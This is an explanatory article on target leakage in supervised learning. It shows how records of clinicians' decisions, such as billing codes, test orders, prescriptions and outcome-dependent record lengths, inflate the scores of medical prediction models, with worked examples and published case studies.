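# Target leakage from records of the decision process, in supervised learning and AI training signals

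## What target leakage is and how decisions leave records

Target leakage occurs when the inputs used to train a predictive model contain information about the answer that the model could not legitimately have when people use it on new cases. The model then scores well on historical data but worse in practice, sometimes no better than chance. Leakage can affect any form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases whose answers are known.

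Much of the data for such models comes from people who were deciding the same question the model is meant to answer. Doctors order tests when they suspect a disease, courts set out findings, software maintainers comment on bug reports, and graders mark the answers from which a language model learns. A model can learn what these people concluded from the records their work leaves, and its test results will then look as though it had learned to recognise the condition itself.

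### One hospital stay as a timeline

A hypothetical hospital stay shows how the records accumulate. A 71-year-old man has a hip replacement on Monday and then develops a bloodstream infection. At 06:00 each morning, the hospital runs a model that estimates every patient's risk of such an infection.

| Time | Event | What enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 05:00 | Symptom: his temperature rises | A reading of 38.6 °C |
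| **Tuesday 06:00** | **Prediction time: the model gives its estimate** | **A risk score** |
| Tuesday 07:00 | Suspicion: a doctor on her round thinks of an infection | Nothing |
| Tuesday 07:20 | Test order: she asks for a blood culture and a blood count | Two orders |
| Tuesday 08:10 | Result: the white cell count comes back high | A laboratory value |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Treatment: a nurse gives the first antibiotic | A drug and a dose |
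| Tuesday 11:00 | Note: the doctor writes up her reasoning | Free text with the word "sepsis" |
| The following week | Discharge code: a coder classifies the stay | A billing code for sepsis |

The *target*, or label, is the value that a model learns to predict for each case. Here it is whether this man develops a bloodstream infection during his stay. A *feature* is any input to the prediction, such as his age or his temperature reading of 38.6 °C. The *prediction time* is when the model must give its output in real use. At 06:00 on Tuesday, the record contains his age, his operation and one raised temperature, but nothing yet about an infection.

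The doctor's suspicion at 07:00 appears in the record only through its consequences: the orders, the antibiotic, the wording of the note and the code. Each of these is a *decision trace*, a recorded sign that someone has judged or acted on the case.

The people who build the model work months later from an archive that holds every row of the table together. A column headed "antibiotic given: yes" doesn't show that the dose came two and a half hours after the 06:00 prediction. The discharge code comes even later, because hospitals finalise such codes only after the patient has left, as *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out.

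### What a leak does to a model's scores

Researchers mostly report a model's quality with two measures. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two infected patients risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three uninfected patients risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The infected patient has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

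*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model puts 100 patients at 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the infection. Calibration can change while ranking stays the same. For example, halving every score of a well-calibrated model makes the probabilities too low but doesn't change the AUROC.

A leak can damage both, as a made-up example shows. Of 1,000 past stays, 50 involved an infection. By the end of the stay, 45 of the 50 infected patients and 95 of the 950 others had received an antibiotic. A model with that single feature learns that treated patients have a risk of 45 in 140, about 32%, and untreated patients a risk of 5 in 860, about 0.6%. Its AUROC on these data is 0.90. On another 1,000 stays from the same archive, not used in training, the AUROC would again be about 0.90, because the antibiotic column has the same defect there.

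If the model is run at 06:00, before anyone has started treatment, it gives every patient a risk of 0.6%. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all patients have the same score. About 5% of them will develop an infection, more than eight times the predicted rate. A real model would have other features, so it would usually lose only some of its performance, which is harder to notice.

### Legitimate for which use

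*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimately available depends on the model's intended use, so the same column can be a valid feature in one project and a leak in another.

Two of these authors had already worked on the idea after winning two data-mining contests. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, give the example of a model that predicts sickness from the number of work days a person has missed. People who miss many days are likely to be sick, but the sickness causes the absences, so a model meant to predict illness in advance should not use them.

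Their main safeguard is a rule about time, which they call "prediction about the future". A model predicts a target *y* from features *x* at a moment *t(x)*, and *y* is determined only later, at *t(x)* + Δ*t*. Under the rule, every value in *x*, for every training case, must be one that an observer had at *t(x)*, unaffected by any later update. A blood pressure reading that someone corrected after the diagnosis therefore breaks the rule, even though it describes an earlier moment. Rosset and colleagues hold that a team that manages to apply the rule is guaranteed to avoid leakage.

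Applying it is the hard part, because working databases change all the time. The group ran into this at IBM while building a model to predict which companies would buy a given product in the year after a fixed date, such as the end of 2006. They wanted to add the text of the companies' websites but could get only the current versions. The name of a purchased product, such as Websphere, often appeared on the buyer's site. A model trained on that text would have used the name to predict the purchase, although the name was probably there because of the purchase. The group deleted the obvious product names by hand and conceded that subtler leaks might remain.

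A record can leak the outcome even when every entry is correctly dated. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a common way of preparing data on sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. Researchers cut a sepsis patient's record at the onset of sepsis, but keep the whole stay of a patient who never had it. The length of the record then reveals the outcome, as does any event typical of the last days in hospital, such as weaning from a ventilator. This leak occurs because the choice of *t(x)* depends on the outcome.

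Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a study that set out to predict who would develop hypertension (high blood pressure) within a year. They granted that the study's team had followed good protocol and tested the model on unseen data from the following year, but the model's features included drugs for hypertension. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, explain why such a feature is unsuitable whatever the date of the prescription. The model would not have this information for a new patient, and the prediction is trivial for a patient already known to take the drugs.

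The hip replacement example shows the same thing if the hospital runs its model at 07:30 instead of 06:00. The record then includes a blood culture order placed ten minutes earlier, which the time rule allows. With the same data, whether the order is a fair input depends on the model's purpose. It is fair if the model is meant to help the doctor judge how likely an infection is in a patient she already suspects has one. If the model is meant to warn her before she suspects anything, the order is not a fair input, because it reflects the suspicion that the warning should precede.

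Rosset and colleagues accept a feature whose association with the target is not causal, as long as it is legitimately useful for prediction. A program cannot determine legitimacy from the data. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate features into types, because the judgement requires knowledge of the field and varies from problem to problem, and they ask researchers to justify each feature in writing. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, add that the form of learning matters. If a model only has to make predictions for a fixed, known set of cases, using information about those cases during training can be valid, but it would be a leak in a model meant for new cases.

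Such a loose standard covers more kinds of leak. In the 2012 journal version, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues argue that earlier accounts were too narrow for some documented leaks, including those where the cases are not independent draws from one population. A definition that starts from the modelling goal covers both these leaks and a misdated prescription.

### A leak with no decision behind it

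Some target leaks don't come from anyone's judgement of a case. The best-known example is from the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest on breast cancer that Siemens Medical Solutions organised. Contestants received data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots on the patients' mammograms and described each with 117 numbers. The main task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be malignant.

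Rosset and colleagues plotted the data before modelling and found that the patient identifier, an arbitrary number, predicted cancer. The identifiers fell into separate ranges:

| Patient identifier | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

Within the top range, all 18 patients with cancer had identifiers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, as did only 3 healthy patients. The team gave its model the identifier range as an extra feature and won, scoring 0.0933 on the contest's measure against 0.089 for the runner-up. The pattern also held in the test data, so the contest's held-out test could not expose it.

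The team guessed that the organisers had merged data from several institutions, perhaps a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later gave another explanation: to get more positive cases, they had put together examples from different time periods. No radiologist's opinion had slipped into the identifier. The assembly of the dataset had created the association. (In another contest of the same year, INFORMS 2008, the organisers' attempt to delete the answer left traces that gave it away.)

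It is not certain that the identifier was a leak, as the winners themselves point out. If each range stood for a region where cancer is more or less common, a model for use across those regions could legitimately use the identifier, though a direct indicator of the region would be better. If patients were placed in a range because they had cancer, the identifier is a leak, because it depends on the outcome the model is meant to predict. Rosset and colleagues think the second explanation fits this contest, and the organisers' search for extra positive cases also suggests it.

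### Faults that look similar

Several other faults also produce scores that do not survive real use, and many authors put some of them under the heading "data leakage".

Train-test contamination occurs when a model's test data overlap with its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that had observations of the same patient in both sets, although its claim was about new patients. Splitting the data by patient fixes this, but it doesn't fix a leaking feature, which is in every row of both the training and test sets.

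A model overfits when it memorises quirks in the training cases. Testing it on fresh cases from the same source reveals overfitting, but a model with target leakage passes that test, as in the antibiotic example.

Distribution shift is a change in the population or the practice between training and use. It can affect a model even if all its inputs were legitimate, and Kapoor and Narayanan treat the resulting failure to generalise as a limitation related to leakage but distinct from it.

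In privacy leakage, information flows in the opposite direction, out of the model to people who should not have it. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) reviews how sensitive data leaks from a trained model, by accident or through an attack.

Researchers disagree about what counts as leakage. Apicella and colleagues object that existing classifications mix leakage with biased evaluation. For example, someone who tries many models on one test set and reports the best will overstate its quality, but Apicella and colleagues hold that no knowledge has passed from the test data into the training. Their concept is cleaner here, but Kapoor and Narayanan have a practical reason for using a wider one, because either fault misleads readers of a scientific paper about equally.

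### How common leakage is

The available figures are for leakage in the wide sense. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, from 17 fields, in which researchers had examined the use of machine learning in their own field. Together, the papers reported errors in 294 studies, and all 22 reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most of the researchers who looked for errors read only the published text, not the code.

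Their running list has since grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies, according to the latest count (May 2024) on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Nearly a quarter of the affected studies, 156, come from a single review of 171 studies in law.

At most about a third of the studies on the list had target leakage in the narrow sense, meaning an input that should not have been there. The list gives the pitfalls that each review found, and only seven of the 41 entries, covering 228 of the 648 studies, mention illegitimate features. That count is an upper limit for the list because five of the seven entries report other faults too. The share could well be higher outside the list, since noticing that a particular column was filled in too late takes knowledge of the field, while any careful reader can spot a missing test set.

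Automated counts of leakage have the same problem. Apicella and colleagues describe an analysis that detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available pieces of code, but they object that no one can tell whether a suspicious pattern is legitimate without knowing the task the code was written for.

Leakage can substantially distort a field's findings. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four contained leakage, and one had used proxies for the target as features. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

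### From a decision to a model

Decision traces reach a model in three ways. First, some records, like the discharge code, did not exist or were not yet final when the model had to answer. Second, some records are available in time but already contain a judgement, as the culture order does for a model that runs at 07:30. Third, the decision process produces the label itself. "Infection" in the training data may mean only that a coder assigned the code for it, or that certain measurements met an official definition. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) observes that such measurements, unlike leaking features, are legitimate inputs, but cause problems when they also define the output. A model can then use only information that was available in time and still learn how people assign the label, which may differ from who is ill.

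## Records made at or after the outcome

The most direct leak comes from a field that someone fills in once they know the outcome. In a typical hospital database, one table has a row for each stay, with the admission date and whether the patient died. Another table lists diagnostic codes, each with its stay number. To build a training set, a researcher joins the tables on the stay number, which puts every code in the same row as the patient's age and first blood pressure. As with the antibiotic column in the hip replacement example, the row doesn't show when a code was recorded.

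Most such codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which US hospitals use for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who arrives with abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies of cardiac arrest several days later. On the first day, the only diagnosis available is "unspecified abdominal pain". A model trained on the finished record receives the appendicitis, shock and cardiac arrest together, so it has little left to predict. Discharge summaries cause the same problem as inputs, because doctors write them at the end of the stay.

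### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death in hospital from these codes alone, excluding vital signs, laboratory values and drugs. They used 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Of these admissions, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They split the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in the training set.

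On the test set, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, random forest 0.971, and XGBoost 0.973. Published models that used the same hospital's data and many more kinds of input scored lower. A model without blood pressures or laboratory values should not outperform models that include them unless its inputs contain information the others lack.

The logistic regression shows what that was. Its odds ratios give the factor by which each code multiplies the odds of death, with the other codes held fixed. These are six of the twenty highest:

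| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

A code for brain death records the outcome itself, and cardiac arrest is often the last event before death. The palliative care code is a decision trace, since it usually means that doctors had stopped expecting a cure. In Ramadan and colleagues' feature-importance rankings, the do-not-resuscitate code came first for XGBoost and second for random forest, behind palliative care. XGBoost also used a code for procedures not done because the patient had declined them. A model with these inputs predicts death largely from the fact that doctors, patients and families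 had already prepared for it.

Other codes on the list are less clear-cut. A patient with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the skull and the brain) may arrive in a coma, and a scan can show the bleeding within the hour. The code is recorded late, but the doctors knew about the bleeding early, and a model could legitimately use that information if it came from a source with a reliable time. Some of the 0.97 therefore reflects real knowledge about how ill the patients were. Visual loss and sinusitis probably have little bearing on whether a patient dies. Ramadan and colleagues describe such entries as rare diagnoses that were more frequent among patients in this dataset who died.

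The code "superficial injury of cornea", typically a scratch on the surface of the eye, ranked 17th in importance in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor complaints when a patient is stable, so the code marks someone at low risk of death. If they are right, the model learned from doctors' record-keeping rather than from the injury itself.

This is a guess, though, and neither the paper nor its preprint tests it. The preprint gives the same explanation for a different code, external haemorrhoids without complications, which was important in the random forest. XGBoost's importance score measures how much a feature improved the model's fit, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. A corneal injury could also be a sign that a patient is very sick, because people who are unconscious on a ventilator can't blink to protect their eyes. Comparing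 death rates in patients with and without the code would be an easy first check.

### Why present-on-admission flags don't solve the problem

US hospitals flag each diagnostic code to show whether the patient already had the condition on arrival. Keeping only the codes for conditions present on arrival would at least remove a cardiac arrest on the fifth day.

However, coders assign the flag only after they have assigned the codes, under instructions from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (the agency that runs the main US public insurance programmes) that Ramadan and colleagues cite. The flag also shows when the disease began, but leakage depends on when somebody recognised it. The man with abdominal pain already had appendicitis when he arrived, so a coder would correctly flag it as present on admission. A model that received the flagged code on his arrival would have a diagnosis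 that his doctors had yet to make.

Codes from earlier admissions are safer, although hospitals sometimes edit them during payment disputes with insurers. Another option is a problem list (the running list of diagnoses that doctors keep during care), if each entry has a time. MIMIC has no times for its codes and no codes from the problem list. Where a database has times, Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the system stored each entry, which comes close to rebuilding the record as it stood at the prediction time.

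### How many published models use late codes

To see how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 and collected 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with the most cited per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes as inputs, even though both databases come with explicit warnings against using an admission's codes to predict its outcomes.

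The 37 studies used the codes, but their results may not have depended on them. The review does not report which codes each study used. A code for diabetes mostly records what the doctors already knew, and Ramadan and colleagues accept that chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits are safe to treat as known. Some of the studies predicted length of stay, delirium or kidney injury, and a palliative care code probably reveals less about kidney injury than about death.

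Measuring how much of a published model's performance comes from the leak would require retraining the model without the late codes and comparing the scores. Ramadan and colleagues did not do this for the 37 studies. Their own experiment cannot provide the figure either, because their models had no inputs other than the codes. The AUROC of 0.97 shows that the codes alone can give almost perfect predictions, but a model with forty other inputs might lose anywhere from almost none to most of its apparent skill without them.

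They suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can check less, but say they have no evidence for this. The problem also occurs outside MIMIC. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, lists information from after the prediction date among four recurring sources of leakage in models of kidney disease.

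### Drugs for a disease that nobody has coded yet

Diagnostic codes leak when used as inputs because they are recorded too late. When a late code is used as the label, an input recorded before it can also leak, as in the hypertension study that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used records from a network covering almost 95% of Maine's population. They trained a model on 823,627 people, with data from 2013 as inputs and new diagnoses in 2014 as the target, and tested it on 680,810 people one year later. A person counted as a new case when they first received a diagnostic code for essential hypertension, the common form not caused by another disease. The team excluded anyone who had such a code before the target year.

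The AUROC was 0.917 in the first group and 0.870 in the second, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models. According to Ye and colleagues, the model was already running in real time in Maine.

The study had removed earlier diagnoses but kept earlier prescriptions, which made up 98 of the model's 169 features. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found that five of the top six features in the ranking in the study's appendix were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

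Suppose a doctor diagnosed a woman with hypertension in 2012 and put her on lisinopril, but the network has no diagnostic code for the condition until she changes practice in 2014. The prescription looks like an early warning because it comes before the recorded diagnosis, but she already had the disease. The model has identified an existing diagnosis that was missing from her records. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that the model may be doing this for many patients.

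The study itself gives some support to this reading. Maine's records masked mental health diagnoses for privacy, so Ye and colleagues used prescriptions for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia as stand-ins for them. By the same logic, a blood pressure drug can stand in for hypertension, and other researchers treat it that way. *Value of Multiomics Over Clinical Risk Factors in Hypertension Prediction* counts the purchase of a thiazide (such as hydrochlorothiazide) or a dihydropyridine calcium channel blocker (such as amlodipine) as hypertension. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* uses the dispensing of blood pressure drugs as its label. That study's AUROC was about 0.77, but it used 25 inputs and a ten-year horizon, so the result can't be fairly compared with the Maine model's.

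Doctors also prescribe lisinopril, enalapril and losartan for heart failure and some kidney diseases, and about a quarter of the people in the Maine model's highest risk group had cardiovascular disease. For some of them, the drug was a legitimate sign of a related illness, so the evidence of leakage is not conclusive.

Retraining the model without the five drugs would show how much of its AUROC of 0.870 depends on them. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for this result in their published criticism. The journal invited the study's corresponding author to reply but got no response, so nobody outside the study team knows what the new AUROC would be.

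The critics did run this kind of test on another problem, predicting which patients with COVID-19 would go to intensive care. One input was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after a patient is in intensive care. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care fell from 49% to 17%.

### A diagnosis that arrives with the decision

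In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) compared versions of a model with and without the suspect input. They worked with the emergency department of NYU Langone Medical Center in New York, and could judge both versions against a practical need there. When a doctor decided to admit a patient, staff needed about two hours to prepare a bed, and the patient occupied an emergency bed in the meantime. An early prediction of the admission would let staff start sooner.

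The team began with drug orders because they were the earliest recorded clue. On a first dataset of 5,980 patients, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.80. It performed poorly when a drug was consistent with either outcome. For example, patients receive the contrast agent diatrizoate meglumine before a scan, so the order doesn't show what the scan will find. To resolve such cases, the team collected a larger dataset of 154,580 patients that also included the final diagnosis. On these data, the best AUROC was 0.68 with drugs alone and 0.88 with diagnoses added.

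The team then used software to search, for each patient, for the smallest set of inputs whose removal would reverse the better model's prediction. Almost all of these sets now consisted of diagnoses, and the drugs had become nearly irrelevant. Small bowel obstruction accounted for the predictions of 293 test patients, and the hospital had admitted 290 of them. Appendicitis accounted for the predictions of 93, of whom the hospital had admitted 91.

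At this hospital, doctors decided whether to admit a patient at the time of the final diagnosis, so a prediction based on that diagnosis came too late to save any time. Krause and colleagues concluded that the "labels are leaking" and that the model had become an approximate lookup table of admission rates for each diagnosis.

Even a missing diagnosis could leak the admission decision. "Unspecified" was the most common explanation in the new model. It covered 2,619 patients, and the hospital had admitted about 80% of them. The team traced this to an old policy that had let doctors omit the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so a blank field recorded the decision.

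The jump from 0.68 to 0.88 overstates what the diagnoses added. About half the patients in the larger dataset had no drug on record, including more than 11,000 whom the hospital had admitted. The team suspected a recording error. Without these patients, the drug-only model's score rose back to 0.80.

Krause and colleagues judged the weaker model more useful because it could give an answer while there was still time to prepare a bed, and staff could learn which of its answers to trust. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, was a strong sign of admission, and ibuprofen was a strong sign that the patient would go home. If a patient had received only the contrast agent, staff could ignore the model and wait for the doctor. A model that used drugs first and the diagnosis only in such ambiguous cases would have been better still, but training had not produced one.

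The team based that verdict on reasoning about the workflow and did not measure whether either model shortened patients' waits. The drug data may also contain some leakage, because each drug was recorded as yes or no without a time, and some of the recorded doses could have been given after the decision to admit the patient.

### Records that stop at different points

Correctly timed inputs can still reveal the outcome if the records end at different points depending on that outcome, as in the sepsis data where researchers shortened only the positive cases' records. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls this leak common but gives no count.

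A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Of a hospital's 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis at the end of their second day, and their records stop there. Of the other 950, 100 go home at the end of the second day and 850 stay longer. A model's only input is whether the record is longer than two days. Of the 150 short records, 50 belong to patients with sepsis, so the model assigns a risk of 33% to short records and zero to long ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, even though its input includes no measurements of the patients' health.

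If the hospital runs this model on the second day, all 1,000 patients have short records. Each gets a predicted risk of 33%, although the true rate is 5%, and the AUROC is 0.5. On the third day, the predicted risk of every remaining patient drops to zero.

Many ordinary inputs depend on the length of the record, which few researchers would knowingly give a model. For example, the number of blood tests grows with each day in hospital, and the highest temperature over ten days is likely to be higher than the highest over two because there are more readings.

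Using the latest value of each measurement causes a different problem. For patients with sepsis, that value comes from the hours before onset, while for everyone else it comes from the hours before discharge, when most have recovered. The model then learns to tell people who are falling ill from people who are about to go home, which is far easier than the task on the ward, where nobody yet knows who will go home. Dropping the length of stay from the inputs doesn't fix this. The researchers have to choose the prediction time by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as 06:00 on the second day for every patient still in hospital.

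## Records available in time that already contain a clinician's judgement

At 07:30 in the hip replacement example, the record already contains the blood culture order from 07:20. Using the order breaks no rule about time, but it exists only because a doctor suspected an infection.

Researchers disagree about whether to call an input a leak if it is available in time but already contains a clinician's judgement. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) apply the term "label leakage" to predictions that come after clinicians have begun to treat the patient. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reserve "leakage" for information that arrives too late, and treat dependence on a clinician's judgement as a separate problem. Such inputs can have a large effect on a model's score.

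### A test order and a physical sign

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. Doctors order a test for 80 of the sick patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. A physical sign, such as a raised temperature, appears in 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sign and the order are independent once disease status is known, although real doctors would often order the test because of the sign.

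A model receives two facts about each patient: whether the sign is present and whether a doctor has ordered the test. It doesn't receive the test's result. From the archive, it learns these risks:

| Test ordered | Sign present | Sick | Healthy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48 | 9 | 84% |
| Yes | No | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| No | Yes | 12 | 171 | 6.6% |
| No | No | 8 | 684 | 1.2% |

The order alone gives an AUROC of 0.875. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, there is a 76% chance (0.80 × 0.95) that only the sick patient has an order. In another 23% of pairs the two patients tie, and each tie counts as half. By the same calculation, the sign alone gives 0.70. The two together give about 0.92, and the model would do equally well on new patients from the same archive.

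If the hospital runs the model before anyone has ordered a test, every patient falls into one of the bottom two rows. The model gives a patient with the sign a risk of 6.6%, but 60 of the 240 such patients are sick, so the true risk is 25%. It gives a patient without the sign a risk of 1.2%, when the true risk is 5.3%. The AUROC falls to 0.70, the value for the sign alone, and the predicted risks add up to about 25 sick patients when there are actually 100.

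The model predicts lower risk when no test has been ordered. That was reasonable in the archived records, where a missing order usually meant that a doctor had seen the patient and found no reason to test. Earlier in the stay, a missing order means only that no doctor has assessed the patient yet.

If the hospital sets an alert at a risk of 20%, the model flags all 125 patients with an order and nobody else, so each alert repeats a decision that a doctor has made. A model that uses only the sign has a much lower AUROC, but it would flag 240 patients before any order, 60 of them sick. The other 180 alerts would be false alarms, which may be too many for the ward, but a doctor could learn something new from the 60 correct ones.

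### The argument and its premises

The case against using such inputs in an early-warning model has four premises:

1. Doctors order some tests because they suspect a disease, so the orders contain information about who has it.
2. Training favours whatever improves prediction, so a model will use that information.
3. An early warning has to come before anyone suspects the disease, when those orders don't yet exist.
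4. The usual evaluation includes predictions made after suspicion.

It follows that a high score in the usual evaluation doesn't show that the model can warn a doctor of something she hasn't noticed.

Yang and colleagues put the start of this argument into mathematics. Let *b*₁ and *b*₀ be the probabilities that a doctor suspects the disease in a sick and in a healthy patient. Let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the probabilities that she orders the test when she does and doesn't suspect it. For patients who are alike in the model's other inputs,

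P(order | sick) − P(order | healthy) = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

The left side is 0.75 in the worked example. If doctors order the test whenever they suspect the disease and never otherwise, *q*₁ − *q*₀ is 1, and the whole gap comes from their ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. If the hospital tests everyone on admission, *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and the order is uninformative. An order is therefore a decision trace only to the extent that someone could choose whether to place it.

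The formula assumes that the disease affects the order only through the doctor's suspicion and the model's other inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the model's output contains no information about the disease beyond what is in those inputs and that suspicion. A model could still help by combining this information well, since a tired doctor may weigh a temperature and her own suspicion badly.

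Yang and colleagues also show how a late alert can look early. Suppose the man with the hip replacement meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:30, and the model raises its alert at 07:30. A study that measures time against the criteria would report four hours' warning. But the doctor ordered the blood culture at 07:20, ten minutes before the alert and 4 hours 10 minutes before he met the criteria. They prove in general that a model can predict the event perfectly, with an arbitrarily long lead, and still raise every alert after the clinicians have recognised the condition themselves.

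These are results about what can happen. How much real models gain from clinicians' judgement is a question for data.

### How much the ordering of tests reveals

*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the results of laboratory tests and the times they were ordered predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. The study used records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year, covering 272 kinds of test.

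For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), merely having had the test was associated with whether the patient survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually less likely to survive. For 22 of these tests they were more likely to survive, often because the test, such as a cholesterol measurement, was part of a routine check-up.

The timing of a white blood cell test can predict survival better than its result. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., it was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them. Survival was also low, at 78.9%, for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test.

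The team then built separate models from the test results and from their timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the last test of the same kind). For 174 tests, at least one of these models predicted better than age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For most tests, though, the best model used both the results and the timing.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one kind of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs. A test at 4 a.m. would add less information to a model whose inputs already showed that the patient was in intensive care, and they found that the clinical setting explained part of the effect of the hour. Some of the rest may be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day. Their study shows that orders contain a lot of information about patients, but not how much of it an early-warning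 model would use.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how far a model could get with almost nothing except clinicians' actions. They took 42.9 million admissions to US hospitals between 2013 and 2018 from a billing database. It listed what the hospitals had charged for, such as a chest X-ray, a troponin test (for heart damage) or an aspirin tablet, but had no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. Their models received the charges up to the end of the first calendar day, together with basic facts about the patient and the admission. They compared the scores with those of a published benchmark that used full records, including notes and test results:

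| Outcome | AUROC, billing charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the shortfall as modest, and argue that a model has to beat the charges-only scores before anyone claims it can guide individual decisions. Their models were also at a disadvantage, because the charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. covered half an hour, while the benchmark had 24 hours of data.

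For death, the difference is more than "modest". An AUROC of 0.95 means that the model misranks 5% of pairs, and one of 0.89 means that it misranks 11%, more than twice as many. The models also used data from different patients, with the benchmark drawing on 216,221 patients from two hospital systems. And similar scores don't prove that the full-record model relied on clinicians' actions, because the patient's condition determines many of those actions. A ventilator charge, for example, reflects both a doctor's decision and the patient's inability to breathe unaided. To separate judgement from physiology, the team would have needed a third model that used measurements but no orders, and a billing database doesn't contain those measurements.

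### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis provides a more direct test, because independent teams have evaluated two versions of one widely used model when clinicians started to act. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US electronic health record company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 throughout the stay. The first version, a logistic regression released in 2018, included antibiotics as an input.

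Kamran and colleagues studied this version in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each hospitalisation up to a cut-off, and then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is). Events like these are *recognition proxies*, timestamped signs that clinicians already suspected the condition. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one came before the patient met the formal sepsis criteria.

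| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients, so a flag from this model carried no useful information before clinicians acted.

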